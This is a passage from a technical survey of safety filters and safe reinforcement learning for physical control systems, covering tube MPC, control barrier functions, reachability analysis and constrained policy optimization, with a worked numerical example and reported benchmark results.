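The policy u = −0.5x can serve as a backup in the running example because it keeps the state within the limits for every allowed error. The shield then only has to check that the next state cannot exceed 1. At x = 0.9, the learned policy's proposal fails this check, so the shield applies −0.45 and the state drops to 0.54. The next proposal also fails, and the backup brings the state to 0.32. There the motor is too weak to carry out the policy's full command, which makes the proposal safe, and the state jumps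 back to 0.86. With no modelling error, the state eventually cycles through about 0.83, 0.50 and 0.30, averaging 0.54, while the predictive filter holds it at 0.90. Switching is easy to implement and to prove safe, but it can perform badly when the policy keeps proposing inputs that are only slightly too large.

Optimisation can also happen entirely before deployment. In *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad (2025) use MPC during training to compute a range of safe inputs for each combination of state and disturbance. At run time, the controller averages stored safe inputs from nearby states. A bound on how quickly the dynamics can change limits the difference between the new outcome and the stored ones. They test the method on a simulated flexible aircraft wing in turbulence.

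The proof requires the effect of the input to be monotonic. This holds in the running example, where any input between two safe ones is also safe. It fails for a car that can pass an obstacle on either side, because averaging a left turn and a right turn steers the car into the obstacle. If an extreme disturbance takes the wing outside the region covered in training, the controller has to retrain on the current state, which takes computing time when a delay is most dangerous.

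### How the guarantee fails in practice

If the solver occasionally finds no plan after a strong gust, the tube may have been sized for bounded noise when the noise is actually unbounded. For example, if w in the running example is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.025, its magnitude exceeds 0.05 on about one step in 22, and a few large values in a row can push the state out of the tube. A wider tube makes this rarer but can't rule it out. *Output Feedback Stochastic MPC with Hard Input Constraints* (2023) therefore sizes the tube from a confidence region and guarantees feasibility only with a chosen probability. In *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025), the uncertainty set comes from data, so the guarantee has to allow for errors in both the estimated distribution and the estimated bound. If each estimate has a 5% chance of being wrong,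 recursive feasibility holds with a probability of at least 90%.

If a designer sizes a tube by hand and makes it too small, the machine breaks its limits even though the solver still finds plans. If the tube is too large, the solver finds no plan from any starting state. Rawlings and colleagues show how easily a tube can end up too large, using a two-state system with limits of 1 and disturbances of up to 0.1. They bound the infinite sum that defines the tube by adding up its first few terms and scaling the result. With three terms, the bound is valid but too loose to leave room for a plan, while plans exist with four or more.

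Several methods compute the safety margins. *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening* (2022) solves a convex program in advance to minimise how much the constraints are tightened. *Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes* (2025) updates the tube and the feedback gain during operation as data improve the model, which lets the controller start from more states than a fixed tube would. New estimates of the uncertainty can be wrong, so *Self-Tuning Tube-based Model Predictive Control* (2022) proves that a plan still exists for an earlier estimate.

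Missed deadlines suggest that the solver is taking too long. A controller can stop the solver early, but the theory of recursive feasibility usually assumes that the solver has finished. *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* (2019) shows that stopping its own algorithm early preserves recursive feasibility if every permitted state has an input that keeps the state within the limits, whatever the disturbance. The running example meets this condition with its actual motor, but not with a motor limited to 0.1. The controller can also store the shifted version of the last plan, which is valid even when the solver returns nothing in time.

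If the terminal set is wrong, the controller instead runs normally for a while and then finds no plan, even though every measured error was within the bound. Lengthening the horizon may delay or hide the problem, as in the example with the weak motor.

In all these cases the controller needs a fallback for when no plan exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even small departures from the model assumptions can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimization problem that penalizes constraint violations instead of forbidding them. This problem always has a solution, and it steers the state back to where the original filter works. Schoellig and colleagues explain that, for convex problems, a large enough penalty leaves the solution unchanged whenever the hard constraints can be met.

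Recovery still relies on the model. In the earlier case where the true a is 1.2 and the state reaches 1.04, a filter with softened limits would apply −0.244, which the nominal model predicts will bring the state to 0.90. If the wind stays at 0.05, the filter keeps the real state from growing without bound, but the state settles near 1.06 and remains in violation.

### Learning the filter's quadratic program

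A predictive filter needs a model and enough time to solve its optimisation problem. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce both requirements by learning the problem itself. For a linear system, the filter chooses a list of planned inputs y that minimises

½yᵀPy + qᵀy, subject to Hy + b ≥ 0

P and q express the distance from the proposed input, so they don't depend on the machine. Only H and b depend on the model and the limits. Yin and colleagues use PPO to learn H and how b depends on the state, with a reward that penalises violations and unnecessary changes to the input. The filter runs a fixed number of solver iterations, typically ten, so its computing time is predictable.

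This structure makes it possible to test the trained filter by searching over every state in a chosen set, and every possible proposal, for the next state that is furthest outside the set or closest to leaving it. If even that state is inside, the set is invariant and the filter keeps the system safe forever. The exact search is very hard, but a simpler convex problem gives a bound on the result. If the bound shows that every next state is inside the set, that is enough to prove invariance.

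The filter can be trained without a model of the system, but computing the certificate requires knowing the system's matrices. The proof also assumes that the dynamics are linear and free of disturbances, and that the solver runs until it converges.

Yin and colleagues compared three filters on a simulated cart-pole, adding noise to the proposed inputs to push the system towards its limits. The learned filter never broke the limits in any setting. A plain neural network trained as a filter broke them on up to 9.6% of steps. The model-based predictive filter found no plan at the highest noise level, and in one tracking test it broke the limits on 68% of steps, compared with 23% without a filter. Across three systems, the learned filter needed 36 to 120 times fewer operations per step than the model-based one.

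But the model-based filter was a weak baseline. It used a linearised model of the nonlinear cart-pole, with no margin for the linearisation error. It also became infeasible on a double integrator, which is exactly linear. With an exact model, a correct terminal set and a feasible starting state, the filter stays feasible whatever input is proposed, so the problem was probably the terminal set, the starting states or the solver. The experiment is good evidence that the learned filter is fast and that a filter without margins can do harm, but it doesn't show that learning outperforms a properly designed robust filter.

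### Robust planning from camera images

Nath and colleagues study robots guided by camera images rather than a list of measured states. One neural network compresses the images into a latent state, a short list of numbers, and a second network predicts how the latent state changes with the input. The conformal bounds on the second network's prediction error, described earlier, replace |d| ≤ 0.10 in the tube.

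At each step, the planner uses system level synthesis to choose the plan and the feedback together, so the tube is not fixed in advance. It solves for matrices that describe how an error at one step affects every later state and input. In the running example with a gain of −0.6, these effects on the state would be 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Adding up their sizes gives the margin for each limit. The planner can therefore shape the feedback to keep the tube narrow where the plan passes close to a limit.

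The limits must also be expressed in terms of latent states, and nobody knows in advance which of these correspond to a collision. Nath and colleagues train a classifier on labelled safe and unsafe images, and raise its threshold until it wrongly accepts only a chosen fraction of held-out unsafe images. Safety therefore depends on the classifier as well as the tube.

They compared the planner with versions that had the same limits but no tubes, on three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot arm had to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 cm. The gripper stayed below that height in 94% of runs with tubes and in 25% to 31% without them. In the second, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. All runs were safe with tubes, and 69% to 78% were safe without them. Slightly fewer runs reached the goal with tubes (89% against 92%). In the third, which limited the angle of an arm's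 joint, every run was safe with or without tubes.

The large difference on the cube task is strong evidence that the margins matter when a learned model is imperfect. The perfect scores are less conclusive, because each task had only about 35 runs. If all 35 are safe, the true probability of a violation could still be as high as 8% at 95% confidence. A test on real arms used the planner without tubes or safety limits, so the evidence for the robust version comes only from simulation.

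The tubes increased computing time by at most about 10%. Each step still took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds on a powerful graphics card, which is fast enough for slow manipulation but far too slow to stabilise a quadrotor.

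## Filters built on barrier functions and reachable sets

A barrier filter checks only the next step each time the policy proposes an input, so it needs much less computation than a predictive filter, which plans several steps ahead. The designer accounts for later steps before deployment by choosing a function that measures how far the state is from danger.

### The barrier condition

A barrier function h is non-negative exactly on the safe set. For the upper limit in the running example, the designer can use h(x) = 1 − x. The discrete-time condition, which *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) credits to Agrawal and Sreenath, is

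h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − η)·h(x(k)), with 0 < η ≤ 1

The constant η limits how fast the state may approach the edge of the safe set. With η = 0.1, the state may cover at most a tenth of the remaining distance in one step. With η = 1, it may reach the edge in one step but not cross it.

The filter cannot know x(k+1) in advance, so it uses the nominal model's prediction x̂(k+1) and subtracts a margin c for modelling error:

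h(x̂(k+1)) − c ≥ (1 − η)·h(x(k))

Like the predictive filter, it then minimises ‖u − u_policy‖², but over the inputs that satisfy this condition and the input limits. This is again a quadratic program if the dynamics and h are linear. Schoellig and colleagues note that in continuous time it is also a quadratic program for nonlinear dynamics, as long as the input enters them linearly.

Suppose the state in the running example is 0.9, η is 1, and the policy proposes u = +0.10. The model predicts a next state of 0.99 + u. Without a margin, the filter reduces the input to 0.01, which puts the predicted state on the limit of 1. But with a = 1.15 and w = 0.05, the real next state is 1.035 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 1.095, which exceeds the limit. With a margin of 0.10, the filter returns −0.09, and the worst-case next state is 0.995. The predictive filter made the same correction at this state.

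A smaller η makes the filter brake earlier. With η = 0.5 and the same margin, it returns −0.14. If the model is exact, the state settles at 0.80 instead of 0.90, because the filter holds it where h = c/η.

### Why the margin keeps the state safe

The proof needs only the amount by which the real h(x(k+1)) falls below the predicted value. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, call this the barrier loss. If it never exceeds c, then

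h(x(k+1)) ≥ h(x̂(k+1)) − c ≥ (1 − η)·h(x(k)) ≥ 0

The first inequality holds because the margin covers the loss, the second because the filter enforces it, and the last because the current state is safe. The next state is therefore safe too, and the same argument applies at every later step. In the running example, the loss is (a − 1.1)·x + w, which is at most 0.10 within the limits. Errors that push the state away from the limit need no margin.

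The proof fails if the margin is too small, as it was for many of Kushwaha and Biron's trained policies. It also fails if no permitted input satisfies the condition, which can happen even when the margin is large enough.

### When no input satisfies the condition

In many machines, the input takes more than one step to affect the limited quantity. For example, a cart with position p and speed v might follow p(k+1) = p(k) + 0.1·v(k) and v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.1·u(k), with a wall at p = 1. At p = 0.95 and v = 1, the next position is 1.05 whatever the input. Because the input doesn't affect the next value of the barrier 1 − p, a filter that checks only that value can't correct the input in time to keep the cart from hitting the wall.

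A barrier that includes the speed, such as h = 1 − p − v, solves this. The input changes v immediately, so the filter can act on it. As long as h ≥ 0, the speed is at most the remaining distance per second. The cart therefore covers at most a tenth of that distance in each step and never hits the wall. Kushwaha and Biron combined height and vertical speed in the same way for a quadrotor's altitude limit.

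The actuator may also be too weak, like the motor limited to |u| ≤ 0.1 that could guarantee safety only from |x| ≤ 1/3. With h = 1 − x and a margin of 0.10, the filter does nothing until the predicted state exceeds 0.90. At x = 0.9 it calls for −0.09, which the motor can deliver, but the worst-case next state is 0.995. From there the filter calls for −0.19, but the motor can deliver only −0.1, so the state can reach 1.09, past the limit of 1. The margin was correct, but the barrier's safe set included states from which the motor could not recover.

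In Kushwaha and Biron's tests, a simulated 3D quadrotor whose thrust could vary by only 10% around hover broke its altitude limit in every episode when it was 5% heavier than modelled. The extra weight used up half of the thrust available above hover. Replacing the filter's learned model with the benchmark's nominal physical model did not help, so the learning did not cause these failures.

Constraints can also conflict. On Kushwaha and Biron's cart-pole, enlarging the margins eightfold left no input that satisfied all the barrier conditions. Enforcing constraints one after another can work worse than enforcing them together. In *CALOS*, Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026) limited a quadrotor's tilt to 60° while requiring a Lyapunov function to decrease. One version corrected the tilt and then scaled down the whole torque until the Lyapunov condition held. Far from the desired path, where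 the quadrotor needed torque most, this removed nearly all of it. On an unfamiliar circular path, this version's average sideways error was 0.35 m, compared with 0.04 m for a single quadratic program with all the constraints.

That quadratic program had a solution in every test, but when the quadrotor started far from its path, the roll angle reached 99.9° and stayed above the limit for up to nine steps in a row. The program had no torque limits or margin for prediction error, which probably explains the violations.

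A filter that keeps h non-negative can still reduce the system's stability margins or even destabilise it, because an active filter changes the feedback loop (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026, *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters*). For linear systems with one linear constraint, Mousavi et al. calculate how much gain error and delay the filtered loop can tolerate.

### Slack variables

Engineers often add a slack variable ξ ≥ 0 so that the program always has a solution. The filter may then violate the condition by ξ, at a price. In the running example at x = 0.9, with a proposal of +0.10, it would minimise

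(u − 0.10)² + λξ, subject to u ≤ −0.09 + ξ

The result depends on λ, the penalty weight on the slack. When λ is 0.38 or above, the filter returns u = −0.09 with no slack, as before. When λ is 0.2, it returns u = 0 with a slack of 0.09, even though a safe input exists, and the worst-case next state is 1.085.

A quadratic penalty λξ² leaves some slack for any finite λ. Even with λ = 10, the filter returns about −0.073 and the worst next state is 1.012. Kushwaha and Biron therefore use a linear penalty, which leaves no unnecessary slack if its weight is large enough.

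The solver returns a success status in all these cases, so an engineer who watches only for solver failures will miss the violations. It is better to log the slack. In Kushwaha and Biron's two navigation tasks, the filter used slack on 0.3% of steps in the square, where it worked, and on 10.6% of steps in the corridor, where 26% of episodes were unsafe.

When a state is already outside the limits, the filter requires only that the violation does not grow. This makes the program solvable more often, but the filter does nothing to bring the state back within the limits.

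### Reachability as a game

A valid barrier function must exclude every state from which a violation is unavoidable. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes these states by solving a game against the disturbance, as H-infinity design does. In the game described by Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, the controller acts to keep the system out of the unsafe set and the disturbance acts to drive it in.

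The disturbance player moves second and can respond to the control input at every instant. This advantage ensures that the guarantee covers whichever wind turns out to be worst for what the controller does, even though real wind doesn't react to the controller.

The value V(x) of the game is the smallest h that occurs along the run when both players play optimally. In discrete time, it satisfies

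V(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

where d stands for the disturbance and any uncertain parameters. A state is only as safe as its current distance from the limit and the best worst-case value it can reach next. In continuous time, the corresponding condition is a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

The computation works backwards from the limits. In the running example with the weak motor and h = 1 − |x|, the worst next state from a large |x| has size 1.15|x| − 0.1 + 0.05. To stay within the limits for one step, the system must start within |x| ≤ 0.91. The bound is 0.84 for two steps, 0.50 for ten and 0.37 for twenty, and it converges to 1/3 as the number of steps grows.

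The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set. From any state outside it, some disturbance forces a violation whatever the controller does. Solving for V also gives a safe controller, which picks the input that maximises the worst-case value of V at the next state.

An engineer can use V as the barrier function in the filter. At x = 0.3 with the weak motor, a proposed action of +0.10 would pass the filter based on h = 1 − x, but in the worst case it would take the state to 0.495, beyond recovery. The filter based on V returns −0.06 instead, which keeps the state within 1/3.

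Bansal and colleagues describe a hardware test in which a quadrotor trained with reinforcement learning under a reachability filter and did not crash. The safety analysis used a simple point-mass model. The filter took over when this was necessary to maintain the computed safety guarantee, or when new measurements reduced confidence in the model behind it.

### The limits of grid computation

Standard software stores V on a grid of states. With 100 points per dimension, three state variables need a million points and six need a trillion. A 12-state quadrotor would need 10²⁴. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports that this approach is typically practical only for systems with fewer than six dimensions.

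Some systems split into smaller parts that can be solved separately. Bansal and colleagues report doing this for quadrotor models with six and ten states. If the parts do not separate cleanly, the designer can treat some states as disturbances, which keeps the result safe but makes it more conservative.

Using a fixed backup controller, as model predictive shielding does, avoids the need for a grid. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) simulates the backup controller and builds a barrier function from the run's smallest distance to any limit and a check that the run ends in a known safe set. The protected set is usually smaller than the largest possible safe set, because a better controller might keep the system safe from some states where the backup cannot.

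### Learned value functions

Neural networks can approximate V without a grid. DeepReach trains a network to satisfy the partial differential equation at randomly sampled states. As *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains, it writes the value as

V(x, t) = ℓ(x) + (T − t)·Π(x, t)

where ℓ is the distance from the unsafe set and Π is the network. At the final time T, the second term disappears, so the value is correct there from the start. Training then works backwards in time. The method still needs a lot of data to locate the boundary of the safe set in high-dimensional systems with complex dynamics.

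Reinforcement learning can instead train a critic on the discrete-time equation, as *CrossSafe* (2026) describes. This safety critic estimates the smallest future distance from failure rather than the sum of future rewards. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) points out two weaknesses of this approach: the learned values are only weakly tied to the true boundary, and the opponent keeps changing during training. Its method works backwards through short windows of time, using the result of each window as the starting point for the next. The resulting filter handled more than 16,000 input values on a simulated racing car, then worked on unfamiliar tracks and on a physical remote-controlled car.

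Such results are far beyond the reach of grid methods, but a learned V lacks the guarantee of the exact one. If the network overestimates V in a few states near the boundary, the filter will accept unsafe inputs there.

### Adaptive conformal switching

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, let the filter adjust to its own prediction errors. Their system has a task policy, a learned safe policy, and a critic Q that predicts the safety value of a proposed input. A conventional filter of this kind switches to the safe policy when Q falls below a fixed threshold. Theirs raises or lowers the threshold during operation:

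1. After each step, it compares Q with the value calculated from the new observation and records by how much Q was too optimistic.
2. It sets an allowance q from the record, large enough to cover a fraction 1 − α(k) of the past errors.
3. It updates α(k+1) = α(k) + λ(α − err), where err is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise.
4. It lets the task policy act only if Q exceeds a small safety threshold by roughly q.

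With a target α of 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α(k) by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. Four successes therefore offset one miss, which matches the target miss rate of 20%. After many misses, q becomes infinite and the safe policy takes over.

The proof bounds the difference between the actual miss rate and the target after T steps. If α(k) starts at 0.2, the difference is at most 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000. The bound holds for any sequence of errors, even if the dynamics change during operation. It limits how often the prediction is too optimistic by more than the allowance, but not how often the machine crashes. Huriot and colleagues call it a soft guarantee, and they do not assume that the learned safe policy is safe.

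The filter was tested on a simulated car that steers around two obstacles using camera images. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per run, over 16 runs of roughly 600 steps each.

| Conditions | Task policy alone | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random speed changes | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random steering changes | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
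| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The car reached its goal every time. On a harder driving task, the number of unsafe steps per 1,000 fell from 140 with the fixed threshold to between 20 and 54 with the adaptive one, depending on α. However, all the filtered versions reached about one goal per run, compared with about six for the task policy alone.

The experiments count a step as unsafe when the learned value function gives a low value, not when the car hits something. They are good evidence that the adaptive rule keeps the car in states classified as safe by that function. They are weaker evidence about collisions, because the filter and the score both depend on the same function, which could be wrong.

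### Limiting the risk at each step

A guarantee on the long-run average still allows misses to cluster at the worst moment, such as when the system is approaching a wall. Trakas and colleagues instead aim to limit the probability that the barrier loss exceeds the margin at each step, given everything that has happened so far.

One filter starts with a large margin known to be safe and tests smaller ones during operation. For each candidate it keeps an evidence score, which starts at 1, grows when the loss stays within the candidate margin and shrinks when it doesn't. In an example that tests whether the risk is below 10%, the filter multiplies the score by 1.05 after a success and by 0.55 after a failure. The candidate passes once the score reaches 20, for instance after 62 successes in a row. If the risk were always 10% or more, the probability of the score ever reaching 20 would be at most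 5%, so the filter can check the score after every step without weakening the test.

The risk may have risen after a passed test. The filter therefore uses a margin only if a known bound on how fast the risk can change implies that the risk is still below the limit in the current state.

In a simulated maze with a risk limit of 30% per step, Trakas and colleagues compared this method with an adaptive conformal rule that targeted the same rate on average. In one setting, the two had similar average margins (52% and 50% of the safe maximum) and finishing times (51.3 and 51.2 seconds). But the conformal rule exceeded the risk limit at some point in 65.5% of runs, while this method never did.

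This approach requires more prior knowledge, because the designer has to supply a safe starting margin and a bound on how the risk changes. Trakas and colleagues derived that bound partly from a known model of the disturbance. A limit of 30% per step also guarantees little over a whole run, since their bound on the probability of leaving the safe set gets close to 100% within about ten steps once the filter starts using smaller margins.

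### Learning the uncertain terms

Better predictions can also reduce the margin. In continuous time, with dynamics linear in the input, the real rate of change of h differs from the nominal one by β(x) + α(x)·u, where β is a single number and α has one entry per input. The filter needs only these terms, however many states the machine has. *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) shows how to learn them from data. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with High Relative Degree for Safety-Critical Control* (2020) extends the idea to limits where the input appears only in higher derivatives of h.

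Suppose we use data from the running example to estimate that a = 1.05. The margin then has to cover only the disturbance of 0.05, and the filter can hold the state at 0.95 when there is no disturbance. Under the same conditions, the original filter, with a = 1.1 and a margin of 0.10, would hold it at about 0.86. But if the estimate is wrong and the true a is 1.15, the new filter permits u = 0.005 at x = 0.9, and the next state can reach 1.09.

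In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, Choi, Castañeda and colleagues (2020) use reinforcement learning to estimate the corrections, with a reward that penalises the difference between the measured and predicted changes in h. They tested the method on a simulated two-legged robot that had to place its feet on randomly spaced stepping stones. Every link had twice the mass and inertia that the nominal model assumed. The filter without learning missed a stone after 5.6 steps on average. After 133 training episodes, the corrected filter completed a 20-step test without missing one.

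The same corrections also worked when the robot had its original links and carried an extra 43 to 72 kg on its torso, a change not included in training. The robot weighs 32 kg, so this range covers only heavy loads, and corrections learned for a heavy robot may be wrong for a lightly loaded one. The method also needs a nominal controller that runs long enough to collect data before it fails. When Choi and colleagues halved the masses instead of doubling them, the nominal controller failed after 0.06 seconds and training did not succeed.

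Both this method and the one from 2019 assume that a barrier valid for the nominal model is also valid for the real machine. That assumption would fail in the weak-motor example if the nominal model overstated the motor's strength. The basic filter in each method has no margin for the error that remains after learning.

*Barrier Bayesian Linear Regression* (Brunke, 2022) keeps a margin for modelling error. Its filter starts from a known bound on that error and uses data to rule out errors that do not occur, so it remains safe while it learns and gradually accepts more inputs. *Neural Barriers* (2026) combines a neural correction that adapts during operation with a worst-case bound on the remaining error that holds at a chosen confidence level. If the input affects the constrained quantity only through its r-th derivative, the filter has to differentiate the neural network r − 1 times.

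## Learning to be safe: constraints, safety critics and varied training

The safety proofs described so far require a model of the machine and a bound on the model's error. An engineer may have neither for a walking robot, whose feet strike the ground at every step. Even after Kushwaha and Biron collected more varied data, their margins often failed on the running robots. Learned safety needs only a simulator or the machine itself, and a signal that marks each safety violation.

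The resulting policies also need little computation to run. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) trained policies for simulated robots with up to 88 state variables, far too many for a reachability grid. Each policy was a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, so choosing an input takes about 10,000 multiplications, whereas a predictive filter has to solve an optimisation problem at that step. However, the designer gives up the worst-case proof, and the assurance that remains depends on the method.

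### A budget for violations

Most constrained training methods start from a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds a cost c to the reward r. The aim is to

maximise J_r = E[Σ γ^k·r(x(k), u(k))] subject to J_c = E[Σ γ^k·c(x(k), u(k))] ≤ d

where d is the cost budget. The simplest approach subtracts a fixed penalty λ·c from the reward. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, includes this version under the name PPOCost. But the designer rarely knows the right λ in advance. If it is too small, the policy exceeds the budget, and if it is too large, the policy gives up reward for nothing.

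Lagrangian methods adjust λ, the Lagrange multiplier, during training. The policy tries to increase J_r − λ(J_c − d), and after each round the algorithm updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_c − d))

where η is a step size. The penalty rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. PPO-Lagrangian, the most common version, uses PPO for the policy's part.

The running example shows how this plays out. Let the policy be u = z − 1.1x, where training can change only the target z, and let the reward be the sum of x over a 100-step run that starts near the target. The simulator has a = 1.1, and each gust is the sum of two independent parts, both uniformly distributed between −0.025 and 0.025. For a target between 0.95 and 1, the expected number of violating steps per run is then C = 20,000·(z − 0.95)². The budget is one. Without discounting, each round makes these two updates from the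 previous values:

z ← z + 0.00002·(100 − λ·40,000·(z − 0.95))

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.1·(C − 1))

| Round | Target z | Violating steps per run | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.963 | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.959 | 1.6 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.954 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.954 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.955 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 0.958 | 1.2 | 0.24 |

The policy gets worse at first because the multiplier needs several rounds over budget to grow. The multiplier then becomes too large, and the policy stays too cautious for about ten rounds. The swings shrink, and training settles at z = 0.957 with λ = 0.35. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) call the multiplier's delay the dual lag and consider it the main weakness of Lagrangian methods. Their method adds a second penalty that acts as soon as the policy is over budget. This penalty is stronger where the cost responds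 weakly to changes in the policy, and weaker where a large correction would overshoot.

If training converges to a policy that meets the constraint, the average cost is within budget on the training system. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy may break the constraint while the multiplier is still adapting, and that a Lagrangian method cannot replace a hard safety filter. Meeting the budget on the training system also doesn't guarantee meeting it on another system. With a = 1.15 and the same gusts, the finished policy in the example would violate the limit on about 64% of steps.

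### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), introduced in 2017, tries to keep every update within the budget instead of waiting for a multiplier to adjust. In the simplified form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives, each update chooses a change Δθ in the network's weights to

maximise gᵀΔθ, subject to J_c + bᵀΔθ ≤ d and ½·ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ δ

Here g and b are the estimated gradients of reward and cost. The last condition defines a trust region, which keeps the new policy close enough to the old one for these estimates to be useful. A line search then shortens the step if the reward or cost estimates for the new policy look wrong. If no policy in the trust region meets the budget, CPO takes the step that reduces the cost most, regardless of reward.

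The guarantee is approximate because it relies on a linear estimate of the cost. At z = 0.960 in the running example, the expected cost is 2 and its slope is 400, so under the linear estimate, lowering z by 0.0025 brings the cost down to 1. The true cost at z = 0.9575 is 1.125, which is still over budget. Brunke and colleagues describe the result as near constraint satisfaction at each iteration. The guarantee again applies to the average cost on the training system.

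CPO can also get stuck when the budget is zero. Suppose a robot can stay outside a room or enter it. Once inside, the robot can either collect a reward safely or make a mistake that counts as a violation. Early in training it sometimes makes the mistake, so entering more often would raise the cost. Wagner and colleagues prove for a small problem of this kind that CPO never makes the robot enter more often, although the best policy enters every time and never makes the mistake. Their method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction, 75% in their main experiments. The rest of the update can go towards increasing reward, including by learning how to behave inside the room.

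### Current results on Safety-Gymnasium

Safety-Gymnasium is a collection of simulated tasks in which robots either navigate around hazards or run under a speed limit. Researchers usually set a limit of 25 per episode on cost, the benchmark's measure of safety violations. Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 methods on nine of these tasks, with five training runs each. Their method stayed within the cost limit on all nine tasks, and on the four navigation tasks it had the highest return of the methods within the limit. On the task in which a point robot heads for goals, it had a return of 23.8 and a cost of 23.7. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 21.8 and a cost of 22.0, and CPO had a return of 22.6 but exceeded the limit with a cost of 26.9.

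On HalfCheetah, however, a method called FOCOPS stayed within budget and earned 43% more reward than CSPO. The scores are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results and so can hide a failed training run. On the navigation tasks, CSPO's costs were between 23.4 and 24.4, so the robots used almost the entire budget. The objective rewards this behavior, even though it falls far short of avoiding hazards.

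Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive budget makes no sense where any violation is a catastrophe. They set the budget to zero for ten existing methods and counted the episodes without violations. They trained each method for 20 million steps, again with five runs. The table gives results for a car that must circle inside a boundary and a point robot that must reach goals among many hazards. TRPO-Lagrangian is a Lagrangian method with a trust region, C-TRPO is a variant of CPO, and CUP projects each update back towards the budget.

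| Method | Car Circle: reward | Car Circle: clean episodes | Point Goal: reward | Point Goal: clean episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 99% | 2.4 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8.7 | 86% | 2.8 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 13 | 81% | 0.11 | 79% |
| CPO | 0.96 | 99% | −1.5 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | 0.56 | 97% | −2.5 | 88% |
| CUP | 9.6 | 75% | 7.2 | 15% |

CPO and C-TRPO were safe on the circle largely because they barely did the task, moving the car back and forth near the centre. On Point Goal, no method that earned a positive reward kept more than 79% of episodes clean. Wagner and colleagues suspect that none of these methods can do much better, because violations are too rare a signal and gradient estimates are too noisy. They recommend adding safeguards at deployment, even to their own method.

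Methods that meet a cost budget on an easy task can exceed it on a harder one. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) trained FOCOPS, CUP and the penalty method P3O on a simulated racing task with a budget of 25. All three met the budget on the easiest level. On the next level, every run exceeded it, with mean costs from 45 to 133, and no method completed any stage of the route. Training lasted only a million steps, so longer runs might have done better.

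Some of the standard tasks are also weak tests of how well a method trades reward against safety. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) found that changing the budget barely changes the achievable reward on most of the speed-limit tasks.

### Rare disasters within the budget

Suppose the simulator in the running example has a = 1.1 in 99% of runs and a = 1.2 in the other 1%, perhaps because a part has worn out. A policy that aims at z = 0.95 never breaks the limit in an ordinary run. In a run with the worn part, the state averages 1.06, can reach 1.11, and is over the limit on almost every step. Like the earlier policy with one terrible run in a hundred, this policy still meets a budget of one violating step per run on average. The multiplier therefore does not rise, and training does not change the policy.

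Wagner and colleagues' results contain a similar pattern. PPO-Lagrangian averaged a cost of 22 on Car Circle, which would have met the usual budget of 25. Since 86% of episodes had no cost, the other 14% must have averaged about 157. These figures combine five training runs, so one or two bad policies may account for most of the cost.

Some methods constrain the worst runs directly. Brunke and colleagues describe a constraint on conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst few per cent of runs. In the example, the worst 1% of runs average about 100 violations, so a limit on that figure would rule the policy out. But the algorithm can measure such runs only if they occur in its sample, and 82% of 20-run batches contain no worn part.

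*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid estimating the worst runs directly. The designer specifies an acceptable distribution of costs, and the algorithm measures how far the observed costs depart from it. This discrepancy gives an upper bound on the risk. Training improves the reward while the bound is below a limit, and otherwise only reduces the cost. On continuous-control benchmarks, this made violations during training rarer and less severe. Information about the policy still comes only from observed runs, so a batch without a worn part gives no warning. The method also caps each run's cost at the budget, so in the example a run with two violations counts the same as one with 100.

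### Safety critics and recovery policies

A budget shapes the policy as a whole, whereas a safety critic judges each proposed input. The reachability critics described earlier estimate the smallest future distance from failure. Many critics in reinforcement learning instead estimate the probability that a failure will follow:

Q(x, u) = E[c + (1 − c)·γ·Q(x′, u′)]

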